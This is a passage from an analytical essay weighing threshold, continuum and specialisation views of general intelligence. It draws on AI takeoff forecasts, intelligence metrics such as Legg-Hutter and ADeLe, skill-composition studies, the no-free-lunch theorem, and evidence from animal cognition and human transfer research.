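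In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson applies the same thought to insects. He argues that most of an insect's intelligence lies in doing many small things reliably in complicated surroundings, so AI researchers who claimed they could already reproduce the core of what an insect does, without those small things, would be leaving out most of its intelligence.

If Hanson is right, a system becomes more general by gaining more and better parts, and no particular part makes it general. His 2014 forecast that software might take centuries to rival human abilities now looks too slow, though. Engineers also didn't have to build the parts one by one, since a single training procedure gave language models skills in law, chemistry and programming together. Yudkowsky had already counted AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go from little more than the rules, as evidence for his side, but Hanson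 disagreed. One learning procedure can still produce thousands of separate skills, so Hanson may have been right about what a trained network contains even if he was wrong about how people would build AI.

### Weaker versions first

In *Takeoff speeds*, Paul Christiano (2018) argued that it is easier to work out how to do a slightly worse version of something than how to do the thing itself. He concluded that somebody will build a slightly worse version of general AI first, and that this version will already change the world a great deal. His argument does not depend on how many parts a mind has.

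Soares and Yudkowsky would point to our ancestors, who went from chimpanzee-like abilities to moon landings with no obvious halfway stage. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting apes for science or technology, so easy improvements in those abilities could go unmade for millions of years, and several came quickly once they began to matter. AI companies have wanted useful general systems all along, so they should already have made the easy improvements. This seems a good reply, but it assumes that companies notice what works. Researchers showed in 2022 that language models answer better when they write out their steps, but OpenAI did not release a model trained heavily by reinforcement learning to do so until 2024.

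Christiano also takes seriously the idea of a line between minds that eventually get stuck and minds that can keep improving without limit. He doubts that AI would cross it abruptly, because developers can trade universality against other qualities, such as speed. A fast system that sometimes gets stuck may be more useful than a slow one that never does. He expects the best available trade-offs to improve gradually.

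According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano made a testable prediction that world output would double over some complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, compared with the world economy's usual 3 per cent or so. He put the chance of a faster takeoff at about one in three.

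Christiano's timelines for AI are now much shorter. In a November 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers do not slow down. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, thezvi (2026) quotes him as saying that his most obvious past mistake was to expect slower progress, and that the pace seems to have roughly doubled in the previous six to twelve months.

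The cause Christiano has in mind is feedback, in which AI systems do more and more of the research that produces the next AI systems, so he has not adopted the threshold view. In a series of public lectures, Christiano (2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*) gave reasons to expect AI to start automating AI research as it already has mathematics. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports the comparison behind this expectation. Christiano thinks that AI produced more mathematical advances in October 2026 than were made in the previous decade, and that machine learning is a similar subject, though messier and more dependent on scarce computing power.

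*Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes how AI progress can be very fast and still continuous. Early systems speed up research a little, later ones do most of it, and progress accelerates. With this feedback, every intermediate level of ability would exist for a while, even if only for a few weeks, whereas in the alternative scenario a single insight turns a pattern matcher into a true intelligence overnight.

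His economic prediction is more doubtful than his argument about ability. If superintelligence arrived in 2027 and doubled world output within the following year, no four-year doubling could have come first. But gradual improvement in reasoning could affect the economy suddenly, for example when systems become reliable enough to work unsupervised. So a failed prediction would not show that reasoning itself had jumped.

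### A scale without gaps

A supporter of the continuum view needs some way to say how general a system is. The most sweeping proposal came from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter in 2007. They pictured an agent that acts in an environment and receives observations and rewards in return, and they counted as an environment anything a computer program could simulate, provided the total reward never exceeds 1. An agent's score is

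Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where π is the agent, μ is an environment, V is the total reward that the agent can expect there, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment. The sum runs over all the environments. Simple ones count for most, because each extra bit of complexity halves the weight.

Suppose the shortest programs for three environments are 3, 5 and 10 bits long, so the environments have weights of 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. An agent that earns 0.8, 0.5 and 0 in them adds 0.1 to its score from the first and about 0.016 from the second. If it later masters the third completely, its score rises by less than 0.001.

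An agent can improve in any environment by any amount, so nothing in the formula marks the point where generality begins. The scale also provably has no gaps. If one agent scores 0.2 and another scores 0.6, a third could toss a coin at the start and then behave like one or the other permanently. Its expected score would be 0.4 with a fair coin, and weighting the coin could give any expected score between 0.2 and 0.6. AIXI, the ideal agent that came up in the dispute between Ruthenis and cfoster0, has the highest possible score.

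The coin-tossing agent also shows that this proves little. It reasons as well as the better agent on some runs and as badly as the worse one on the rest, so its average score falls between theirs even though it never reasons at an intermediate level. In practice, nobody has ever computed a real system's score, because no program can calculate K for every environment and K's value depends on the programming language one chooses.

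In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue that researchers should stop asking whether a model is intelligent and ask a more practical question, how broadly and reliably it performs. Their basic measure is a model's expected performance over a range of tasks, and it doesn't assume that a hidden trait produces that performance. They found that models that did better on the ARC puzzles, a well-known test of abstract reasoning, did not necessarily give the answers people preferred.

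They point out that two models can have the same average even if one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest, so they plot success against difficulty. A general model, in their sense, succeeds on the easier tasks and then declines cleanly as difficulty rises, while a specialised one succeeds on tasks scattered across the range. They measure generality by weighting each level of difficulty by the model's success there, calculating how widely the result spreads around its centre, and dividing 1 by that spread.

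Their formula can, oddly, give a more capable model a lower generality score. A model that solves everything up to difficulty 4 and nothing beyond scores 0.43. One that solves everything up to 2 and from 6 to 8 scores 0.16, which seems right. But a model that solves everything up to 10 scores 0.11, although it can do everything the other two can and more. The score is informative only for comparing models of similar overall ability, where it shows how predictable their limits are. A measure of generality has to include both breadth and reliability, which are different quantities.

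### Combinations that nobody has written down

In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023), Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal offered a theory of why generality should grow by degrees. They treat a text as the product of several skills, such as understanding irony or doing a sum, combined at random. If there are 1,000 skills, there are about 8 trillion possible sets of five. Training a model on one 100-token passage for each set would take more than 800 trillion tokens, dozens of times more text than developers are known to have trained on. A model that succeeds with most sets of five must therefore be combining skills in ways that were absent from its training data.

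They argue that this ability grows with scale. If a model fails on 8 per cent of texts, and a pair of texts counts as a failure when the model fails on either one, then it fails on at most 16 per cent of pairs. A better model that fails on 4 per cent of single texts fails on at most 8 per cent of pairs. It therefore does at least as well on pairs, which involve twice as many skills, as the first model did on single texts. According to the usual scaling laws, the avoidable part of a network's prediction error roughly halves when both the network and its training text grow tenfold. Each tenfold increase should then double the number of skills that a model can combine at a given success rate.

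The weak point is the step from pairs of texts to combinations of skills, since handling two texts one after the other is not the same as using all their skills on one problem. Dingli Yu and colleagues, including Arora and Goyal, tested skills in combination in *Skill-Mix* (2023). They randomly drew a topic from a list of 100 and several skills from a list of 101, then asked a model to write a few sentences on the topic using every skill. For example, a model might have to write about gardening with a metaphor, a red herring and a valid deduction. Small models struggled with three skills, while GPT-4 did reasonably well with five. The lists allow nearly 8 billion different requests with five skills. GPT-4 is now a very old model, so its limit is only of historical interest.

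A follow-up experiment on small models gives stronger evidence because the researchers controlled part of the training. In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024), Haoyu Zhao and colleagues gave the models extra training on texts that combined two or three skills. The models got better at combining four and five skills, and they also improved with skills left out of the extra training. They still did worse on longer combinations, though on the threshold view a system that had learned to combine skills in general should do about as well with five as with three.

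### Eighteen scales of demand

The most thorough attempt to grade real language models is ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), which Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues introduced in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), published in *Nature* in April 2026. They begin by criticising the use of average scores. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8 per cent on a set of AIME problems, but one can't tell from that average whether it will solve a particular problem, even one known to be very easy or very hard.

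So they grade the problems first, using a guide they wrote for each of 18 scales. Each guide gives a description and three examples for every level from 0 (no demand at all) to "5 or above". Eleven scales cover kinds of thinking, such as logical reasoning or understanding other minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The remaining two, atypicality and volume, cover things that make a task harder without requiring better thinking.

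One of their examples is a logic puzzle about five groups, A to E. Every A is a B, every D is an E, some Bs are Cs, and nothing is both a C and a D. The task is to say what follows about A and E, and the answer is that nothing does. This puzzle may be at level 4 for logical reasoning but level 0 for understanding other minds. In another well-known puzzle, Sally puts a marble in a basket and Anne moves it while Sally is away. This puzzle may be at level 4 for understanding other minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning, because predicting where Sally will look requires keeping track of her false belief but no arithmetic.

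Volume refers to the difficulty that test designers add by bundling questions together. If an exercise contains ten simple sums and only a perfect answer counts, small risks of error build up as they do in a task with many steps, though no sum is any harder. Atypicality is meant to account for memorised answers. Of the scales, it comes closest to measuring distance from training data, but only roughly, since a problem that looks unusual to a grader may have been common in some model's training.

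A language model used the guides to grade the demands of 16,108 test items from 20 benchmarks, giving 289,944 grades in all, and the researchers checked that its grades agreed with people's. They then ran 15 language models on the items. For each model and each scale, they plotted the share of correct answers against the level of demand. They used only items on which no other demand exceeded the one being plotted, so that a failure was more likely to come from the ability in question. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the points and took the model's ability on that scale to be the level at which the curve passes through 50 per cent.

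*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, gives the standard equation for such curves. The chance of success is 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))), where θ is the model's ability, b is the item's demand and a is the steepness of the curve. With an ability of 3.5 and a steepness of 2, a model succeeds on 95 per cent of items at demand level 2, 73 per cent at level 3, 27 per cent at level 4 and 5 per cent at level 5.

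Together, the 18 abilities form a profile that can explain failures an average would not predict. Zhou and colleagues imagine a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a task with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model's average ability is well above the task's average demand, but the model will probably fail because the task requires a 4 on the second scale, where the model has a 2.

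The researchers trained a separate program, which they call an assessor, to predict from an item's grades whether a given model would solve it. Microsoft Research, where some of the work took place, put the accuracy at about 88 per cent for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. Always guessing "pass" would also be fairly accurate for a model that passes most items, so the comparison with other methods may be more useful. Zhou and colleagues found that their assessor beat assessors that used the text of the questions alone, and that its advantage was greatest on tasks and benchmarks it had not seen.

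This is respectable evidence for the continuum view. If success depended on a single all-or-nothing property, knowing how much of each of 18 things a task demands should not help so much in predicting success. Different abilities in the models' profiles also depended on different factors. Knowledge depended mostly on the size of the model, while models trained to reason at length, such as OpenAI's o1, did better at logic, mathematics, learning, abstraction and, to the researchers' surprise, understanding other minds. The last result could give the threshold view some support, since it suggests that one change in training improved abilities that seem to have little in common.

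### Whether the two sides tested different things

Researchers have disagreed for years about whether language models reason at all. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) describes ADeLe as resolving the dispute. Some benchmarks need only basic problem-solving, while others need advanced logic, abstraction and deep knowledge, so researchers who used easy tests found reasoning and those who used hard ones found none. On this account, both were partly right, because AI can reason "but only to a point".

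That point has since moved a long way. The 15 models in the study date from early 2025 or before. In late November 2026, thezvi reported that Anthropic had used Claude to cut its proof of the Riemann hypothesis from 17.4 million lines of checkable code to 76,000. He also reported that the company had proved that VP is not equal to VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. On the continuum view, we should expect the limit to move, so the age of the models weakens the slogan more than the method.

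A difference in difficulty surely explains some of the contradictory findings. But many sceptics were questioning how models solve problems, not how hard the problems are. They suspected that models recall the pattern of a solution where a person would work it out, which is possible even when the problem is very hard. Placing two problems at levels 2 and 4 of one scale also assumes that they require different amounts of the same ability. Perhaps the easier problem can be solved by recognising its type, while the harder one needs an entirely different procedure.

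### What a smooth curve can hide

The threshold view's best reply is that a graded score can rise smoothly, or stay the same, while the underlying mechanism changes completely. Of the two bracket-matching machines described earlier, one counts with a hundred internal states, and the other has a stack and can match brackets to any depth. Both score 100 per cent on a test with up to fifty open brackets, so no score on items in that range will reveal that they differ in kind.

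The ADeLe curves cover a limited range of models and demands. All 15 subjects were language models from roughly the same period, so the curves may not describe how success falls as demand rises in a system that works differently. The scales have no upper limit in principle, but the top grade combines everything from level 5 upwards, where a new mechanism would be most likely to make a difference.

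The threshold view is about differences between systems, and it predicts that ability will leap from one model to a slightly better one on all the reasoning scales at once. A sudden drop in a single model's curve would not show this. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues note that the S-shaped curve becomes a vertical step as its steepness grows indefinitely, but such a step would only show that the model has a sharply defined limit, solving everything below some level and nothing above it.

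Models can also fail for reasons other than a lack of ability. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give the example of a choice between $10 for certain, an even chance of $30 and a 1 per cent chance of $500. The $30 option is worth the most on average, at $15. A very cautious model takes the $10 and a reckless one gambles on the $500, though both may be able to calculate the averages. The researchers' predictions improved when they added such tendencies to the ability scores. A benchmark score may therefore jump only because a developer has corrected one of these tendencies.

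Supporters of the continuum view can fairly ask proponents of a threshold to say which mechanism to look for. If a hidden threshold is compatible with both smooth and jagged scores, the threshold view predicts nothing until they do.

### What would count against it

The continuum view is also falsifiable. A strong ability that arrived with no weaker version before it would contradict Christiano directly. In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky thought he might have found one. DeepMind had put great effort into MuZero, a program that learned to play Atari games, and now a program called EfficientZero had reportedly learned them from only 100,000 frames of play. If true, Yudkowsky wrote, this straightforwardly falsified Christiano's view as applied to current AI. But he was having trouble finding out how many frames MuZero would have needed. Without that number and the results of any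 programs in between, nobody can tell whether the improvement was sudden or rapid but continuous.

Smooth trends in indices that combine many benchmarks, which supporters often cite, are weak evidence for a continuum because averaging would flatten all but the largest jumps. A better test would compare closely spaced versions of one model during training. If ability rose abruptly between two neighbouring versions on nearly every ADeLe reasoning scale, including in fields that the intervening training had not covered, that would be strong evidence against the continuum view. It would also count against the view if success stopped falling with distance from the training data.

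Arora and Goyal's theory makes perhaps the most precise prediction. The number of skills a model can combine should double with each tenfold increase in scale, from three to six to twelve. A jump from three skills to fifty between one model and a slightly larger one would be very hard to explain as a difference of degree.

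## The case that no mind reasons generally, and the evidence from humans and animals

The threshold and continuum views disagree about how a mind becomes general, but both assume that human minds are general. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including Turing Award winner and former Meta chief AI scientist Yann LeCun, reject this assumption in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They argue that evolution fitted humans for survival in the physical world, and that we seem general to ourselves only because we can't perceive what we can't do.

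Goldfeder and colleagues consider two reasons for calling humans general: an educated adult can do many different things, such as moving around, planning and thinking abstractly, and people can specialise in almost anything, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. They think both reasons are circular, because both treat the range of things humans do as general. Their main example is chess. Many people consider Magnus Carlsen the greatest player of all time, yet it isn't hard to write a program that beats him. They conclude that he is good at chess only compared with other humans, who are all bad at it.

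They also bring up Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers struggle with things we find easy, such as walking, and do well at things we find hard, such as chess. They argue that a task feels easy to us because our ancestors needed it, not because it is simple.

The chess example gives less support than it seems to for the claim that no mind reasons generally. Carlsen loses because a program can examine millions of positions a second, not because he can't work out what to do. If knights moved three squares and one instead of two and one, he could play a sensible game after a minute's thought, whereas a programmer would have to alter a conventional chess program. How well a mind performs a task is different from whether it can make a start on an unfamiliar one. People can also learn chess and calculus, though our ancestors needed neither.

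Goldfeder and colleagues would measure systems by how fast they acquire new skills instead of by comparison with human ability. They call the goal "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A system would have it if it could learn to outdo humans at any task humans can do, and could also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They acknowledge that this is close to Chollet's definition of intelligence, but they object to his use of the word "general" and to measuring progress against people.

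How fast a system adapts can't be measured without choosing the tasks. If one system learns bookkeeping in an hour and surgery in a hundred, and another needs ten hours for each, which adapts faster depends on how much weight each task gets. Goldfeder and colleagues leave open how to decide which tasks are useful. Speed also comes in degrees, so a supporter of the continuum view could adopt their measure without changing position. Many people also use "general AI" to mean a system that quickly learns every useful task.

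Their view is partly about words, but they also predict that a specialist will beat a generalist with the same resources. For example, they don't expect the best AI for folding proteins to be the best one for folding laundry. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein program, supports this prediction. Results in mathematics support it less clearly. DeepMind reached the silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad with two systems built for mathematics. A year later it reached the gold-medal standard with a version of its general language model, though that version had extra training in mathematics.

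### The no-free-lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues rely on a theorem that a small example can illustrate. Suppose a learner has five kinds of mushroom and knows that the first three are safe. The other two could both be safe, both be poisonous, or be one of each in either order. A learner who guesses that both are safe gets 2, 0, 1 and 1 right in these four cases, an average of 1. Guessing that both are poisonous gets 0, 2, 1 and 1 right, also an average of 1. If the four cases are equally likely, no way of learning from the three safe mushrooms does better on average than tossing a coin.

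David Wolpert proved the general version in 1996. Averaged over every possible way of sorting things into two classes, every learner is 50 per cent accurate on cases it hasn't seen. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that no learner can succeed at every problem, because a learner can succeed only by making assumptions that suit a particular kind of problem.

The weakness of the no-free-lunch argument is that its average gives equal weight to every possible rule, and almost all possible rules have no pattern. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) make this point in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*. They measure pattern by the length of the shortest program that produces the data, the same quantity that Legg and Hutter used to weight their environments. At most about one in a million strings of 1,000 yes-or-no labels can be shortened by 21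 bits or more. A world chosen at random from all possible worlds would almost certainly contain nothing to learn, and a specialist would do no better there than a generalist.

Real data are different because they usually compress well. Goldblum and colleagues took networks designed for images and gave them tables of figures on subjects such as airline delays, laid out as if each figure were a pixel. The tables had no spatial structure, but the networks still fitted the correct labels more readily than random labels. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, gave higher probabilities to simple number sequences than to complicated ones, and so did untrained networks of the same type. A preference for simple patterns is an assumption, as the theorem requires, but it seems to suit a great many subjects.

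The theorem therefore rules out only a learner that works in all conceivable worlds, which nobody needs, but it permits one that can handle most of the problems in ours. Goldblum and colleagues don't show that such a learner would reason well, because their experiments concern finding patterns in examples, which is only part of working out an answer step by step.

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that if a system divides a fixed amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, each task gets practically nothing. But this assumes that every task needs its own effort. Someone who has learned fractions doesn't have to learn them again for cooking, music and carpentry. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share a structure, and they warn that it can hurt when the tasks compete for space in the same network. They cite models that send different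 queries to different parts of the network as evidence that engineers already need specialisation. But those parts specialise within one broad system, much like the mind of many parts that Hanson described.

### Hassabis's reply

LeCun had already said on a podcast in 2025 that there was no such thing as general intelligence and that our own generality was an illusion. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS" and Deepmind CEO Hassabis fires back publicly*).

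Legg and Hutter's score measures universal intelligence, meaning how well a system does across all the environments that a computer can simulate. Hassabis sets a lower bar for generality, which is that a system's design would let it learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thinks that human brains and today's large AI models roughly meet it, based on the same comparison with Turing machines that Ruthenis used. He grants that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in what it is learning. But he draws the opposite lesson from the chess example, because he finds it remarkable that brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

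Goldfeder and colleagues reply that humans are neither universal nor general, even in Hassabis's sense. They doubt that brains are approximately Turing-complete, but say it would make little difference if they were, because people with finite memory, time and attention can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

Neither standard is much use for comparing minds. An ordinary laptop meets Hassabis's, and nothing can meet the one that Goldfeder and colleagues use, because nearly all possible problems have no pattern to find and any physical system can handle only a tiny fraction of them. Knowing what share of the problems with patterns people can solve would be more informative, but nobody knows how to count those problems.

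The claim that humans have blind spots is harder to dismiss. Supporters of the threshold view can answer that we should have run into ours by now. If octopuses had a kind of intelligence we lacked, we should sometimes see them succeed in ways nobody could explain, and this doesn't seem to happen. But if a pattern were too complicated for any human to follow, we might mistake it for chance.

### Skills added one at a time

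The way companies build language models gives the specialisation view some support. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research group Google Brain, writes in *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General* that training on the public web made these models far more general than earlier programs, which could each do a single task. Once companies had used nearly all of the open web, progress became piecemeal. To improve a model's grasp of one programming language or one corner of finance, researchers may have to find or generate large amounts of text about it, remove the duplicates and poor passages, and paraphrase the rest. To teach a model to use a web browser, they may build many simulated environments where it can practise a narrow set of tasks.

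In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) goes further, arguing that models get good at whatever they have a chance to practise, without building up a single general ability. He cites Mechanize, a company that makes practice environments, where an engineer may spend a week on one that corrects a single observed failure. For most jobs, he writes, the web contains writing about the work but no record of the work itself. It has plenty of advice on how to play the board game Dominion, for example, so a model learns to write convincing advice, which is not the same as learning to win. He compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games.

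Ng doesn't extend his account to people. He says that a typical human has read and practised far less than a leading model, yet can handle a much wider range of tasks. So his evidence supports the view that models are specialised but counts against the same view of humans.

A system built piece by piece may still be able to do things its builders didn't put in, as students can even though schools teach one subject at a time. The test is whether, after many corrections, a new one also fixes failures that nobody worked on. Reed allows that reinforcement learning may generalise better than Mechanize's description implies, but he wrote in May 2026 that he had yet to see compelling evidence of it. Claude Opus 5's wins in the hidden-rule games came later that year and might be such evidence, though practice on similar games could also explain them.

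### Apes, pigeons and the idea of sameness

Supporters of all three views cite humans as evidence. Those who hold the threshold view think our ancestors crossed a threshold that chimpanzees did not, those who hold the continuum view think chimpanzees have the same ability to a lesser degree, and those who hold the specialisation view think each species has its own set of skills.

Charles Darwin held that human and animal minds differ in degree, not in kind. Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) argue in *Darwin's mistake* that he was wrong. They think that many animals can learn how things relate to each other, but that only humans can compare the relations themselves when the things look nothing alike. For example, preschool children understand that a nest is to a bird as a doghouse is to a dog, even though a nest doesn't look like a doghouse.

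Animals seem to pass a simple version of this test. The experimenter shows the animal two identical objects, AA, and rewards it for choosing another identical pair, BB, over a mixed pair, CD. If the first pair is mixed, the animal has to choose a mixed pair. Apes can learn this, and baboons and pigeons can learn it with larger groups of objects.

Penn and colleagues suspect that the animals are only judging how varied each display looks. Variety can be measured as entropy, which is log₂ n bits for n different icons, each shown once. Sixteen different icons have 4 bits of entropy and two have 1 bit, while any number of identical icons has 0. An animal that judges by variety should therefore find "different" much harder to recognise when there are fewer icons, but "same" no harder. Joël Fagot and colleagues tested baboons with samples of sixteen icons and of two. As predicted, the baboons'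 choices fell to chance with two different icons but were as good with two identical icons as with sixteen. Human subjects were hardly affected by the change. The experiment had only two baboons and two humans, but other experiments have also found that pigeons and baboons do much better with sixteen items than with two.

Another group of baboons learned to judge whether two objects looked the same, and to sort objects into food and non-food. They then had to treat two foods as "the same" even if they looked different. On average they needed a further 14,576 trials before they got 80 per cent of new pairs right. If they had a general idea of sameness, they should have applied it to the new task sooner.

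The best candidate for an animal that reasons by analogy was a chimpanzee called Sarah, who could complete patterns of the form "large triangle is to small triangle as large crescent is to small crescent". Later tests showed that she was counting how many features changed. She treated a change of colour and shape as equivalent to a change of size and shading, because each involved two changes. She had also judged analogies about the uses of things, such as "padlock is to key as tin is to tin opener", but by 2008 nobody had repeated that result with her or any other animal.

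This is some of the best evidence for a difference in kind between minds, but Penn and colleagues propose something narrower than the threshold view. Their standard is a system that builds thoughts out of separate symbols and keeps track of the role each symbol plays, so that "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" use the same parts in different roles. They say minds approximate such a system to different degrees. In their judgement, animals can form lasting memories of particular things and combine them in new ways, but can't think about a role apart from whatever fills it. They conclude that a living creature can have some of these abilities without the others. That would make the human advance a new mechanism added to a mind that already had several of the necessary parts.

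### The replies to Penn and colleagues

The journal published the article with a set of commentaries. In *Discontinuity between human and nonhuman minds?*, Bownds (2008) describes the reaction as mainly vigorous opposition, with several commentators citing dolphins and birds.

A dolphin named Akeakamai learned a language of gestures in which three gestures could tell her to take one object to another. She then correctly followed instructions of four and five gestures the first time she saw them, without being taught the longer forms. Once, when the destination object wasn't in her tank, she carried the other object to the paddle she normally pressed to answer "no". Judging how varied things look can't explain this, because she had to keep track of which object to move and which to leave in place. This seems to be the strongest counterexample, although the evidence comes from the people who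 trained her and concerns very few animals.

The evidence from bees is weaker. According to *A reconstruction theory of relational schema induction*, bees that have learned a rule about sameness and difference apply it to new pairs more often than chance would predict. Penn and colleagues could again say that the bees respond to how alike things look. Wasserman (2008), in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, suggests that animals might achieve more advanced relational thought if they had whatever early experience prepares children for it. Nobody yet knew what that experience was, so his suggestion was a hypothesis for further experiments.

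Suddendorf (2008), in *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies*, offers a simpler explanation for the apparent gap between chimpanzees and us: all our closest relatives are extinct. If we could test *Homo erectus* and the Neanderthals, they might fill much of it. We can't tell from a wide gap between surviving species whether our ancestors crossed it in one step or many. Suddendorf also considers it premature to conclude that a single trait explains the whole gap.

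### A bigger primate brain

If human reasoning depends on something wholly new, we might expect to find it in the brain. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel looked for it by dissolving brain tissue and counting the cell nuclei in small samples to estimate the total. In *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009), she reported that a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly the number expected for a primate brain of its size. A rodent brain with that many neurons would weigh about 35 kilograms. The human cerebral cortex holds about a fifth of the brain's neurons, a similar share to that in many other mammals. On this evidence, the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain, with roughly three times as many neurons as a chimpanzee's.

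Herculano-Houzel's finding counts against the idea that humans have a uniquely enlarged organ of reason. But the number of neurons doesn't show how they connect, and two machines with the same number of transistors can do very different things. The finding is also consistent with the view that general reasoning appears once a system is large enough, because it describes a bigger version of the same design with very different abilities.

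### How culture could widen a small difference

Two species can differ far more in what they achieve than in their individual minds. Suppose each generation of a group invents one new technique and passes on a fixed share, r, of what it knows. In the long run, the group will know 1/(1 − r) techniques. A group that passes on half of its knowledge ends up with 2 techniques, and one that passes on 99 per cent ends up with 100. The individuals in both groups are equally inventive, so the second group's advantage comes entirely from teaching and copying, which language makes much more reliable.

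In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to two-and-a-half-year-old children, chimpanzees and orangutans. The children and the chimpanzees did about equally well on problems about space, quantity and cause. On social problems, such as learning a solution by watching someone else, the children succeeded about twice as often as the apes. We would expect this if humans start out with a talent for learning from each other and acquire much of their reasoning afterwards.

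Michael Tomasello and Hannes Rakoczy wrote that a child who grew up alone on a desert island would have a mind not very different from an ape's. Penn and colleagues disagree, because they think the ability to reason about relations would be useful even to a creature that could not tell anyone its thoughts. Nobody can run this experiment, but psychologists have tried the reverse, raising apes among people. In the late 1940s Keith and Catherine Hayes began to bring up a chimpanzee called Viki in their home, and she learned to say about four words. A chimpanzee's vocal tract isn't suited to speech, and other apes have since learned many more signs, but no ape has learned arithmetic or history as children do. So culture is not enough without a mind that can absorb it, and that mind must differ from a chimpanzee's, though perhaps not by much.

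Soares bases his forecast of a sudden leap on the difference between humans and chimpanzees. If accumulated culture explains most of that difference, the comparison supports his forecast much less. Language models learn from an enormous written record of human culture from the start, so they can't gain the same benefit a second time.

### Whether practice in one field helps in another

Studies of transfer in humans seem to support the specialisation view. Around 1900, many schools justified Latin and geometry as general exercise for the mind. Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth tested this idea in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function upon the Efficiency of Other Functions* (1901). In one experiment, people practised estimating the areas of rectangles until they were much better at it, then estimated the areas of larger rectangles and other shapes. Only part of the improvement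 carried over, and unevenly. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice at one task helps with another only to the extent that the two have specific elements in common. They had few subjects, but later work has mostly supported their conclusion.

Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet have combined the results of many such studies. They express the benefit of training as an effect size, the difference between the average scores of the trained and untrained groups divided by the spread of scores. With an effect size of 0, the average trained child would score at the 50th percentile of the untrained children.

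| Training | What the tests measured | Effect size | Percentile of the average trained child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (2016) | School subjects and thinking skills | 0.34 | 63rd |
| Music (2017) | School subjects and thinking skills | 0.16 | 56th |
| Working memory (2017) | Similar memory tasks | 0.46 | 68th |
| Working memory (2017) | Other abilities | 0.12 | 55th |

Most of the studies behind the figure for chess compared chess lessons with ordinary schooling. Children who get a new activity and an enthusiastic teacher may do better for a while whatever the activity is. When researchers gave the comparison group something equally new to do, the benefits of chess and music mostly shrank, often to almost nothing. Sala, Gobet and others reviewed earlier meta-analyses in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (2019) and estimated far transfer at about zero after adjusting for the effects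 of a new activity and for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

By contrast, *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning* (1988) found that some graduate training improved students' reasoning about everyday problems. Darrin Lehman, Richard Lempert and Richard Nisbett tested graduate students of psychology, medicine, law and chemistry at the start of their courses and again two years later. One question was why the best batting average in baseball is often about .450 after two weeks of the season, although no player has ever finished a season that high. A few lucky games can produce an extreme average, but luck evens out over a whole season. Training in psychology and medicine greatly improved students' answers to questions about statistics and evidence. Training in psychology, medicine and law improved their handling of "if … then" statements. Training in chemistry made no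 difference to either.

These results are compatible. Chess lessons teach facts about chess, few of which are true of anything else. A psychology course teaches that small samples vary more than large ones, which is as true of baseball as of experiments. The chemists also studied a demanding science, but their courses gave them little practice with uncertain evidence. The psychology students had learned a particular rule that applied elsewhere, rather than becoming better at reasoning in general. Thorndike and Woodworth could call that rule a common element, but a theory that allows such abstract elements can explain almost any case of transfer after the fact.

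People also often fail to use a rule they already know. In *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980), Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak had students read a story about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several roads at once. They then asked the students how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays that would harm healthy tissue at full strength. The answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Only a minority of students used the story to find this answer until the experimenters mentioned that it might help, and then most of them did. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed a similar pattern in the hidden-rule games, where it could nearly always win once someone had told it the rules.

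None of this refutes the threshold view. If nearly all adults can already reason generally, chess lessons can't give them the ability. Transfer studies measure whether training strengthens general reasoning, not whether people have it. They do count against a different idea that people often attach to the threshold view, that general reasoning works like a muscle and hard exercise in any one subject strengthens it for all the others.

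Researchers looking for a threshold in humans would have to study people on both sides of it, and young children are the obvious candidates. According to Penn and colleagues, children start to judge things by their relations rather than their looks between the ages of two and five, depending on the subject and how complicated the task is. This spread doesn't rule out a single new ability, though one might expect such an ability to appear in every subject at about the same age. A child who knows nothing about locks can't see what a padlock has in common with a tin, so the ability could be present well before it is visible in every subject.

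## Whether abilities appear suddenly as models grow

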